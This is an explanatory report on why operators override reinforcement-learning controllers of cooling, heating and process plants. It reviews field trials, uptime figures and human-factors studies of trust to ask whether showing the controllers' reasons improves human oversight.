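# Why Operators Override Learned Controllers, and Whether Transparency Improves Their Oversight

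## What does an operator of a learned controller oversee, and what counts as an override?

A learned controller is a rule for running a machine or plant, which a computer has worked out by reinforcement learning. The computer tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The resulting controller is usually a neural network that takes in measurements of the plant and outputs settings for its equipment. Such controllers now run or advise on the cooling of data centres and large buildings, heating networks and industrial processes, and researchers test them on simulated air traffic. A human operator usually supervises the controller and can refuse, change or replace its actions. An override is any such intervention, from correcting one temperature to switching the controller off.

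Operators are there to override a controller that is about to do damage, but when they override one that works well, they lose the savings that justified installing it. Engineers who see this happen often blame opacity. They argue that nobody can see why the controller acts as it does, so it should be designed to provide explanations. Testing that diagnosis first requires establishing what the operator supervises and how the operator can intervene.

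### State, action, reward and policy in a chiller plant

A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a large building. The water picks up heat as it circulates through the building, then returns to the plant. Chillers, large refrigeration machines, move that heat into a second loop of water, and outdoor cooling towers release the heat to the air by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane ran on two such plants.

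The state is the set of 50 sensor values the controller works from, such as water temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine is on, refreshed every five minutes. The engineers selected them from 176 available measurements. The action is the set of twelve values the controller issues at each five-minute step. Some are setpoints, which are target values for a lower-level control loop to hold. Each chiller's water temperature, for instance, can be set between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). Others are counts, such as the number of cooling towers to run. The reward is the score for the step, calculated as the negative of the energy the plant consumed in those five minutes, so lower consumption scores higher.

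The policy is the mapping from states to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The search runs under constraints. Luo and colleagues had 59 on the actions themselves and 24 on later sensor readings, such as a ceiling on the temperature of the supply water. They also dropped the discounting by γ and looked a fixed 15 minutes ahead, partly because facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand.

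At each step their program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions within the action limits. Ten neural networks, trained on records from the plant, predict the energy use of each candidate and its effect on the constrained readings. Where a reading has an upper limit u, the program keeps a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread, and α is a caution factor that the engineers set to 1. Among the remaining candidates the program normally selects the one with the lowest value of the same sum for energy, so that the spread works as a penalty on actions about which the networks disagree. In 5% of steps the sign of that penalty flips. The program then favours a promising action about which the networks disagree, in order to collect informative data. Over a full day of control this comes to about fourteen actions that are partly experiments,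 and an operator would struggle to tell them from the rest by looking at the setpoints.

### Where the reasons are

Most chiller plants run on a written set of rules called a sequence of operations, which engineers program from experience and physics. If the sequence starts a second chiller, someone can find the line of the program responsible.

In model predictive control (MPC), engineers instead build a mathematical model of the plant. At each step, a computer uses the model to predict the effects of possible actions and selects the best action by a stated criterion. An engineer can retrace the calculation through the model's equations, although no written rule links a reading to an action.

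Engineers specify a learned policy's reward, limits and list of measurements, but not why a particular pattern of readings should lead to a particular setpoint. Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the reasons afterwards by comparing their controller's actions with those of the rule sequence. The controller often called for colder water from the cooling towers than the rules did. The towers use more power to produce colder water, but the chillers then need less, and total consumption was lower when the setpoints were lower.

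In another of their examples, which is harder to spot from the control room, the supply water could be no warmer than 45 °F, and the controller set a chiller to 47 °F. The limit applied to the supply sensor, which read 2 °F lower than the chiller's own sensor, so the water stayed within the limit. An operator who compared the setpoint with the limit would have seen an apparent violation and had reasonable grounds for correcting it.

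How much of a learned controller's workings an operator can see depends on how it is built. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned a model of a data-centre floor from data and used the model's predictions to control the floor, which puts it somewhere between MPC and a pure learned policy. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) used reinforcement learning only to tune the parameters of written operating recipes for chemical processes and of the simple controllers beneath them. Operators can still read the steps of such a recipe, even though its parameters come from training.

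### The layers of an installation

A learned controller rarely moves a valve directly. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the control layers for a research factory's heating network in Darmstadt, which has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and storage tanks. At the bottom, local control loops on an industrial computer sequence the pumps and valves and hold the temperatures. Above them, supervisory control determines what runs and at what setpoint. A rule-based program does this by default, and the learned controller overwrites that program's commands every three minutes.

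Safety limits apply to both. In production mode, the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C. If it leaves that range, the installation switches back to the rule-based program, which serves as the fallback controller until the temperature is back in range and the learned controller resumes. The operator supervises the whole system, including the safety limits and the fallback controller.

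*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes further checks in Google's data centres. The learned controller, which runs in the cloud, tests its actions against the operators' list of constraints, and the control system on site then tests them again. In the chiller plants studied by Luo and colleagues, the building management system could also modify an action before passing it to the equipment. An operator who sees a pump behave oddly therefore cannot assume that the learned controller commanded it, because the cause may be a local control loop, a drifting sensor or a safety check.

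### Advisory mode and direct control

In advisory mode, the controller proposes actions and a person decides whether to carry them out. Under direct control, the actions go to the equipment unless somebody intervenes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Google's data-centre managers at first received recommendations and chose whether to implement them, and Google later gave the algorithm direct control of several sites. Gamble and Gao attribute the change to the operators, who had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

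An operator who is busy elsewhere in effect rejects the recommendation in advisory mode but lets the action through under direct control. A low acceptance rate in advisory mode may therefore reflect workload more than disagreement, and a low override rate under direct control may only mean that nobody was watching.

### Forms of override

Overrides differ in how much authority they take from the controller and for how long. In rising order of severity:

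1. Adjusting an action: the operator changes one value, such as a water temperature, and leaves the rest in place.
2. Rejecting an action: the operator discards it and keeps the old settings or enters new ones. The controller continues at the next step.
3. Tightening the permitted range: the operator narrows the limits within which the controller may act, which affects every later action.
4. Switching to manual operation or to the fallback controller: the learned controller loses all authority until somebody restores it.
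5. Decommissioning: the site removes the controller or leaves it off for good.

Tightening the allowed range is the easiest intervention to overlook, because the controller still appears to run undisturbed. A tight enough range can remove most of the controller's benefit even if the log shows no rejected actions. Luo and colleagues found several times that the rule sequence had taken actions the learned controller would have selected if its constraints had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. Google deliberately narrowed the range when it introduced direct control, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety.

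Switching to the fallback is more visible. In the chiller plants, the rule sequence ran by default, and the learned controller took over only when Trane, the building system's operator, flipped a switch. Trane or the developers could disable the controller whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to bring it back.

Safety logic can also return the plant to rule-based control without any human decision. The chiller controller lost control if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints left it with no action to output. An automatic fallback suggests a problem in the controller, its data or its limits, but isn't evidence of what the operator thought. If a log records only which controller was active, these fallbacks can't be distinguished from real overrides or from planned changes,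 such as the alternating days on which Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers. The distinction is less clear when an operator tightens a limit until no permissible action remains, because the fallback is automatic but the operator caused it.

### Trust, reliance, disuse and misuse

Trust and overriding are different things, although distrust is the usual explanation for overrides. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which for a learned controller means letting its action stand.

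Trust is only one influence on whether operators rely on automation. Others that Lee and See list include workload, operators' confidence in their own skill, and the time and effort needed to engage the automation. Effort was an obstacle for Google's operators, who learned from the recommendations but found them too laborious to carry out. An override alone is therefore weak evidence that an operator distrusts the controller.

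Reliance can go wrong in two ways, and Parasuraman and Riley gave them their standard names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. As examples of misuse, Lee and See cite pilots who failed to take over as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators, some of whom rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes both failures as frequent. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering the people who must work with the result. Abuse can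 cause both misuse and disuse.

Appropriate reliance means letting sound actions stand and overriding harmful ones. A needless override replaces an action that was at least as good as its replacement, and a missed override leaves a harmful action in place. Whether either error has occurred depends on the plant as well as the operator. In simulation, the Darmstadt heating controller beat the rule-based program on operating cost and on keeping the supply warm enough. Lademann and colleagues report that in a three-day trial on the real network, it fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 K, compared with 1.1 K for the rule-based program, and cost slightly more to run. An operator who switched it off during the trial would probably have been right, even with little understanding of why it acted as it did.

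Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how well it matches what the automation can do. Trust should also be specific to particular functions and situations. For example, an operator may reasonably accept a controller's pump settings and still check how many chillers it starts.

### The transparency claim

This report tests the claim that operators override learned controllers because they cannot see the reasons for the controllers' actions, and that showing them the reasons will therefore improve oversight. Transparency is how much the interface shows about what the controller is doing, why, what results it predicts and what its limits are. An explanation is information about why the controller took an action or how it behaves in general.

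The idea that transparency helps operators oversee controllers is older than learned controllers in industry. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, designed a decision-support system for operators of model predictive controllers after finding that existing displays relied on tables of numbers. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, a review of drug production by Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), says that operators used to single control loops may disable advanced controllers whose actions they do not fully understand or trust, and that operators more readily follow recommendations if they can see how the system derived them. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports energy savings of about 4% on industrial compressed air, analyzes which inputs drive the policy, and presents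 the two results together as support for trustworthy deployment.

The causal claim holds only to the extent that opacity leads operators to override. MPC complicates a simple version of this claim, because operators disable these controllers even though engineers can retrace the calculations. The claim therefore has to be about what the operator can see and follow, since written equations alone are not enough. Lademann and colleagues raise a different doubt, that the problem is broader than explaining individual actions, because even a controller that performs well may run the plant in patterns far from the familiar rules, and operators may dislike it for that.

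Whether transparency improves oversight depends on what "improve" means. Shahab and colleagues cite a predictive-maintenance experiment in which explanations made participants decide faster and trust the system more, but neither result shows that they decided correctly more often. The same review describes a study of battery faults in which explanations failed to build trust because operators kept noticing mismatches between the model's predictions and the real state of the battery. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have known the model's limitations. But if the predictions were wrong, lower trust was the better outcome. Lee and See, who recommend revealing how automation works, advise designers to aim "for appropriate trust, not greater trust".

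Whether opacity causes needless overrides and whether explanations improve oversight are separate questions. Opacity might cause most needless overrides even if the explanations engineers can produce do nothing to prevent them. Or operators might override mainly because of workload and past failures, and a good explanation could still help them catch a harmful action. Operators' complaints about opacity are evidence only on the first question. An experiment in which explanations raise acceptance is evidence on the second, but only if some of the proposed actions were bad.

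## What is known about overrides in real deployments?

Most research on learned controllers takes place in simulation, with no operator to override the controller. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 2,892 papers on using these two methods to heat, cool and ventilate buildings, of which only 4% focused on trials in real buildings. In an earlier review they cite, which covered only reinforcement learning, about 11% of the 77 studies took place in real buildings. Lademann and colleagues found very few real deployments in industrial energy systems. A learned controller for a cooling system in the chemical and pharmaceutical industry, for example, ran only in simulation.

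Reports of trials in real buildings usually give energy savings but include little about the work of keeping the controller running. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 field papers and found that 13 reported the costs of deploying, operating and maintaining the controller or discussed related difficulties. They also judged that 71% of the trials used test protocols that may give unreliable estimates of performance. In those trials, even a complete log of overrides would not show whether the operators had switched off a good controller.

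Overrides can be hard to detect from a large deployment's total energy savings. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* describes a learned controller for economizers, which cool a building by mixing in outdoor air, on more than 10,000 rooftop units at over 200 sites. If people switched off the controller on 1% of those units, about 100 would be running without it, but the total savings would hardly change.

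### The DeepMind and Trane trials

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on two chiller plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, during the change between cooler and warmer seasons. Control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule sequence. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

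The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as often as the rules did. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so the savings would probably have been larger compared with an ordinary plant. The controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to capacity, so the controller had fewer choices to optimise.

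The published account gives much less detail about interventions. Luo and colleagues write that they noticed some data problems only after "observing that BCOOLER was kicked out" (BCOOLER is their controller). Either the automatic fallback or a person could have removed it. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of removal happened or how long the removals lasted. It also gives no reason for a pause in the experiment in August, which appears as a flat stretch in one of the savings graphs.

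The savings figures compare hours under one controller with hours under the other, so they measure how well the learned controller did while it was running, not how much of the time it was allowed to run.

The trials do show how an override can arise without distrust of the algorithm. Before the trials, the developers drew up the controller's constraints with Trane and the facility managers. The managers had never had to write their requirements down in this form. They could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some requirements were also complicated. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, including values that the managers could change over time. A manager who overrides the controller may therefore be enforcing a constraint that nobody thought to write down.

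The developers also had little time, because the facility managers expected the learned controller to match the rules within a few weeks and a plant produces only about 300 five-minute samples a day. They had roughly ten times as much data from the rule sequence, but the rules repeated the same settings so often that the neural networks learned to ignore them when predicting energy use. So for some relationships, such as the effect of running more pumps, the developers trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was in control.

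Overrides therefore deprive a controller of the data it learns most from, about 2,000 samples for each week it is off. The loss matters most at the start, when the controller has the least data and the managers have seen the fewest results. Savings grew during the trial, as they would if the controller improved with more data, but Luo and colleagues say that software fixes and autumn weather may also explain the growth.

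The controller's preference for colder water from the cooling towers shows how an operator could override a good action and believe the override had helped. If colder water does save power overall, an operator who restored the rules' fixed setpoint would immediately see the towers use less power, but the chillers' power use would rise by more than the towers saved. The evidence for the overall saving is weaker than the alternating-day comparison, because it comes from a few moments that Luo and colleagues chose for their similar weather, load and numbers of machines running. The paper doesn't report that any operator restored the setpoint.

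An override log would also need to record which part of the system people had overruled. The developers wrote separate rules to decide how many chillers to run, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the decision required looking further ahead than the 15 minutes the learned networks covered. An operator who stopped a chiller would have been overruling those rules rather than the networks, even though the plant was nominally under learned control.

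### Data centres, a heating network and a house

The chiller controller grew out of the one in Google's data centres, which moved from recommendations to direct control between 2016 and 2018. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators accepted the recommendations, or how often they overrode the system once it had direct control. Such figures would be hard to apply to other buildings anyway. Luo and colleagues point out that a data centre's demand for cooling is fairly stable, whereas demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside. They also note that the data-centre system had fewer actions to choose from and fewer constraints to satisfy.

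The Darmstadt heating network provides a direct comparison between a learned controller's promise in simulation and its performance on real equipment. Lademann and colleagues report these results for the learned controller and the rule-based program:

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real network, rules | Real network, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
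| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The simulation covered 90 days, while each real run lasted only three and began with the plant in a different state, so small differences on the real network mean little. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. The engineers had calibrated the simulation against the plant, and over two days its gas and electricity totals came within 5% and 6% of the measured values, but this still wasn't close enough for the controller's performance to carry over to the real network.

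The learned controller studied by Lademann and colleagues kept the active storage tank constantly in use, often switching it between charging and discharging, and never started the second heat and power unit. This kept operation stable but didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suspect that the controller lacked forecasts and gave too little weight to later rewards. They did not measure whether this unfamiliar pattern made operators less willing to accept the controller.

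They also publish no count of automatic fallbacks. Their evaluation continued during any fallback, so the learned controller's result includes any periods when the rules were correcting the temperature. Without a count, readers can't tell how much the rules contributed to that result.

In a home, the people affected by the controller are also best placed to interfere with it. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a learned controller adjusted the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana for a month in winter. It used 20.9% less heating energy than a fixed schedule of setpoints, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6% to 38.4%. Much of the saving came from keeping the house at an average of 18.3 °C instead of 19.9 °C. When the researchers adjusted for the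 difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%.

The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times. The first report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get cold. On the other two occasions the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they wanted at that time. These two complaints were not overrides, but they show that a controller can meet its stated target and still give people a reason to intervene.

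For their energy analysis, Mulayim and colleagues kept only the 23 days with at least 20 hours of operation and no communication problems. This is a sensible way to measure what a controller saves while it runs, but in a building where people often switched the controller off for an afternoon, it would exclude the days when they did so. A controller can also stop running without anyone choosing to switch it off. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of controllers in a commercial test building where failures often came from communication errors rather than from the algorithms.

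### Switched-off process control

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with operators switching off complicated controllers for much longer. Their controllers are mostly MPC, which the industry calls advanced process control. Plants track each controller's service factor, or uptime, the share of time it is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites an average uptime of 86% from a survey that Shell reported, and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. At 77%, a controller is off for the equivalent of 84 days a year. Both figures are second-hand, and as quoted, neither separates time off because of operators' decisions from time off because of breakdowns and maintenance.

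The same article says that 25% of these installations fail within months and another 40% within about three years, when support is inadequate and nobody monitors them. Control Global, another trade publication, says that about 65% of projects without regular model maintenance are turned off in their second and third years. The first article's figures also total 65%, so both publications may be using the same source, and their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. If the figures are roughly right, a three-month trial is too short to show whether operators will keep a controller on, especially when its developers are watching it closely.

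Uptime also doesn't show whether operators have narrowed a controller's limits. In *Switching off*, Boder, a process-control consultant, describes being called to an oil refinery where the optimiser on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, had been off for quite a while. The operators had gradually tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until there was almost nothing left to optimise. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. He gives no figures, and a consultant mostly visits plants in trouble, so his experience can't show how common the problem is across the industry.

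Operators can also interfere in less obvious ways. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems*, they sometimes change a setpoint to speed up a controller's response to a disturbance instead of waiting for it to respond. Engineers can detect this in ordinary plant data because the setpoint changes unusually often. A plant without an override log could use the same method to estimate how often its operators intervene.

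Once a controller is off, it may stay off for reasons unrelated to the original problem. In *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira drew on the chemical company Braskem's experience with 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. They list several causes of low uptime, including operators who don't know when they may turn a controller back on, and operators who are reluctant to do so because they don't know why somebody turned it off. Sometimes nobody reports that engineers have fixed the fault. An override that was justified on one shift can then continue needlessly into the next.

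These findings only partly apply to learned controllers. Both MPC and learned controllers adjust many settings together, push the plant towards its limits and depend on sensors and local control loops that deteriorate. But an MPC model generally stays the same until someone updates it, whereas Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day. Daily retraining may help a controller keep up with ageing equipment, but it can also change behaviour that operators have just got used to. The process industry's record therefore can't provide an override rate for learned controllers.

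### Did the overrides help?

Average savings don't show whether an override was a mistake, because operators don't override at random times. Suppose a rule sequence uses 1,000 kWh every hour. Over 100 hours, a learned controller uses 880 kWh in 95 of them and 1,200 kWh in the other five, for an overall saving of 10.4%. Two operators each hand control to the rules for five hours, an override rate of 5%. The one who picks exactly the five bad hours raises the saving to 11.4%, while the one who picks five hours at random lowers it to about 9.9% on average.

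In the chiller trials, the learned controller's energy advantage over the rules shrank on hot, busy days, but a small average advantage remained. Switching to the rules on those days would therefore have increased energy use on average, but by less than on mild days. The operator might still have had a good reason to switch, for example if the plant was about to exceed a limit. To judge that override, somebody would need to know what the operator saw and estimate what would have happened without the intervention. That information was not published for any of the trials described here.

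The evidence from process control consists mainly of practitioners' judgments that some overrides are unnecessary and others are justified. Boder thinks operators often switch off large controllers unnecessarily because they don't take the trouble to isolate the part causing the problem. He also describes controllers with missing constraints or wrong models, and considers it legitimate for operators to switch off a controller that nobody has trained them to use. Such a controller might be acting soundly, but an untrained operator has no way to supervise it.

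Overrides can also help engineers notice problems. Boder notes that a few sites lock some of the limits, so operators who dislike what a controller is doing have to switch it off. The plant loses the controller's benefit for a while, but the engineers then have to deal with the problem. When operators can quietly tighten the limits instead, the problem may go unnoticed for much longer. But Boder adds that locked limits leave good operators less room to use their judgment.

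How much is lost when an operator overrides a controller also depends on what takes over. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes how facilities engineers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory programmed simple schedules for changing setpoints that imitated an MPC system. The schedules achieved much of the MPC system's energy savings with far less complexity. An operator who switched from the advanced controller to schedules like these would give up only part of the savings.

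## Why do operators distrust a learned controller?

Only a minority of data-centre operators say they would trust AI to run their equipment. In 2025 Uptime Institute, a company that inspects and rates data centres, surveyed more than 600 operators. It found that 35% would trust AI to control equipment, including cooling setpoints, which learned controllers typically adjust (Uptime Institute, 2025). IEEE Spectrum reports that only 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations, even if it had trained on years of historical data.

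Operators accept other uses of AI more readily than they accept AI control. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), most would let AI analyse sensor data and predict maintenance needs. The models for those tasks can be as hard to inspect as a learned controller, so opacity alone doesn't readily explain the distrust of AI control. One difference is that a person can check a maintenance forecast before acting on it, while a setpoint may go straight to the equipment. But the survey covered AI in general, and some respondents may never have worked with a learned controller. Their answers indicate how much they distrust AI control but don't explain the reasons.

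### Opacity

A controller that has found a cheaper way to run the plant can produce the same odd setpoint as one that is working from a faulty sensor. An operator who can't see the reasons can't tell the two apart. Suppose that 2% of a controller's actions are faulty, and that faulty actions look odd to the operator 80% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time. The chance that an odd-looking action is faulty is then

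(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

An operator who overrides every odd-looking action would therefore override about six sound actions for each faulty one.

Explanations can improve these odds only if those for faulty actions look different from those for sound ones. Suppose the operator finds the explanation convincing for nine in ten suspicious-looking actions, whether they are faulty or not. The operator then intervenes less often, but the share of overrides that catch a fault stays at 14%, and the operator now lets through nine in ten of the faults that used to look suspicious.

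Many papers treat opacity as the cause of distrust without testing it. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) refers to "operators who require explanations and safe manual overrides" and cites earlier work for this. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) name trust as one of three barriers to advanced control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, arguing that operators cannot interpret or override black-box controllers. Their paper reviews 66 studies of language models and does not test that claim. They also describe the binding obstacles as institutional and operational. For example, many buildings are old and poorly documented, and connecting an advanced controller to them often takes more effort than the savings justify.

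*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong that identifies three obstacles to reinforcement learning in buildings: the time and data that training requires, weak security and robustness, and poor generalisation. Opacity isn't among them, but Wang and Hong reviewed technical studies, so their list doesn't show what bothers operators.

There is little direct evidence from operators. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) asked three experienced industrial press operators to make maintenance decisions at a simulated control panel. One interface showed only an AI system's warnings and error codes. The other also showed causes, cues about the system's confidence and recommended actions. With the warnings-only interface, the operators' trust varied more and they spent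 more effort working out what the warnings meant. Three participants were too few to test these patterns statistically.

Apak also observed that operators were sceptical of outputs that didn't fit how the line normally ran, and that even a seemingly correct warning could be unwelcome if it interrupted the work. Better information about causes would not necessarily solve that.

### Unfamiliar strategy

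An operator can understand what a controller is doing and still think it is the wrong way to do the job. Westin (2017) studied this in air traffic control in *Strategic Conformance*, a term for how closely a system's apparent way of solving a problem matches the operator's own.

Reinforcement learning rewards a controller for its results, so training doesn't keep it close to established practice unless engineers restrict it. Lademann and colleagues report that engineers did this in the Darmstadt heating network by deriving the learned controller's possible actions from the rule-based program. This made operation more stable but left less room for improvement. The controller still learned an unfamiliar routine for the storage tank.

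The main experiment on strategic conformance came from MUFASA, a European project on automation in air traffic control. The operators were 16 experienced air traffic controllers. In the first week they worked unaided in a simulator, resolving conflicts in which two aircraft were on course to come too close together. The researchers rotated each traffic scenario into several variants so that participants would not recognise it. In the fourth week the participants faced the scenarios again with suggested solutions on the screen. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict their own way.

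Participants believed that the suggestions came from automation, but no algorithm was involved. Half of the suggestions repeated the participant's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. The colleague might, for instance, have turned the other aircraft, or changed its speed instead of its heading. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had not recognised their own solutions.

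Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, after 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9. The display gave the same kind of information in both cases, so the gap in acceptance came from whether the solution matched the participant's own approach, not from a difference in opacity.

Surprisingly, participants rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that repeated their own solutions (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page gives 61). They rejected 111 of the 256 that came from colleagues. If they would have rejected a quarter of these even with a familiar strategy, the unfamiliar strategy accounts for fewer than half of the 111 rejections.

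The experiment couldn't show whether the 64 rejections came from distrust of machines. Participants thought a machine was advising them, but nobody received the same suggestions attributed to a person. The instructions may also have encouraged rejections. The researchers told participants that a suggestion would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and invited them to find solutions they preferred.

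In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested whether air traffic controllers respond differently to a suggestion depending on its supposed source. They told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a colleague and others from automation. The participants accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, and a single rejection was too little to establish any difference in behaviour. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same in both conditions. Two respondents admitted accepting suggestions they disagreed with.

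Participants may also have rejected some suggestions because they were inconsistent, so the suggestions poorly matched what they would have done that day. Westin and colleagues had 14 participants solve the same disguised conflict four times. Participants were fairly consistent about the general approach, such as whether to steer an aircraft behind or in front of the other, but less so about details such as turning left or right. Seven consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, yet none of the participants chose that arrangement when the researchers later asked how they would solve the conflict. In the original experiment, some of the "own" solutions were also averages of a participant's several attempts instead of exact copies.

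Westin and colleagues also tested two displays with nine trainees. The trainees found one display much better for understanding the reasons behind a solution, but they accepted suggestions equally often with both.

Learned controllers may propose strategies much stranger than a colleague's. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, cite AlphaGo, the program whose 37th move in a 2016 game of Go surprised experts and helped it beat one of the world's best players. They argue that such a strategy can look like a mistake until its benefits appear much later. They also doubt that a simplified model of the controller, a common basis for explanations, would preserve what makes the strategy work. If they are right, explanations are weakest for the strategies operators most need explained. But their argument is based on games, and a chiller plant has fewer possible surprises.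 For example, the learned preference for colder tower water in the trials by Luo and colleagues can be explained in one sentence.

Engineers could avoid the problem by making controllers imitate their operators, but the controllers would then offer little improvement. Westin also warns that imitation can raise acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. An operator may accept a bad action because they would have made the same mistake.

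### Seen errors

People may also lose trust in a controller because they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reaction algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether to bet their bonus on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

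Later results support part of this finding. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found that after bad advice, people's use of automated advice fell more sharply than their use of human advice, though it did not find that people generally preferred human advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This counts against the idea that people dislike algorithms from the outset, but it doesn't contradict the 2015 result, because the participants had generally not watched the algorithm fail.

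Older research on automation is also mixed. Westin's review describes a study by Ma and Kaber in which students received driving directions from a person or a machine. Trust fell after errors by either, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between them. The review also describes a study by Wickens and colleagues of a system that warned air traffic controllers of possible conflicts. Although 45% of its alarms were false, the controllers kept using it largely as before. They anticipated problems and checked the alerts against the raw traffic data.

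Cooling plant operators have fewer ways to check a learned controller's decisions than air traffic controllers have to check an automated warning. Air traffic controllers can look at two aircraft and judge whether they are converging, but nobody can tell by looking at a setpoint whether it will save energy over the next hour. One visible failure may therefore affect operators' trust more than many small savings that nobody sees. A learned controller like the one in the chiller trials also experiments on purpose, and some of its experiments will turn out worse than the usual choice.

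According to research that Westin reviews, people may forgive automation less readily because they can't see how it reached its decision. They blame a person's error on circumstances but a machine's on a hidden, permanent defect. Explaining when and why the system errs could correct that impression where it is wrong. But a controller with a fixed policy will usually repeat an error when the same readings recur, until somebody retrains it. In that case the operator is right to expect more failures, and it helps to know which conditions cause them.

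Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (2025) describes trust as a persistent challenge despite AI's positive track record in running facilities. If this is correct, AI's past errors can't fully explain why operators distrust it.

### Knowledge the controller lacks

Operators often know things about a plant that its sensors don't record. A technician may be working on a pump, or a production line may be about to start an hour early. The operator may also know that a sensor has drifted, while the controller keeps using its readings uncorrected.

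A controller can lack a lot of information even in a well-equipped plant like the Darmstadt network. Each storage tank there has three temperature sensors, but the water settles into layers of different temperatures, so three readings aren't enough to determine exactly how much heat the tank holds. The engineers also excluded demand forecasts and each machine's heat output from the controller's inputs. Lademann and colleagues point out that ordinary factories usually have fewer sensors than this one.

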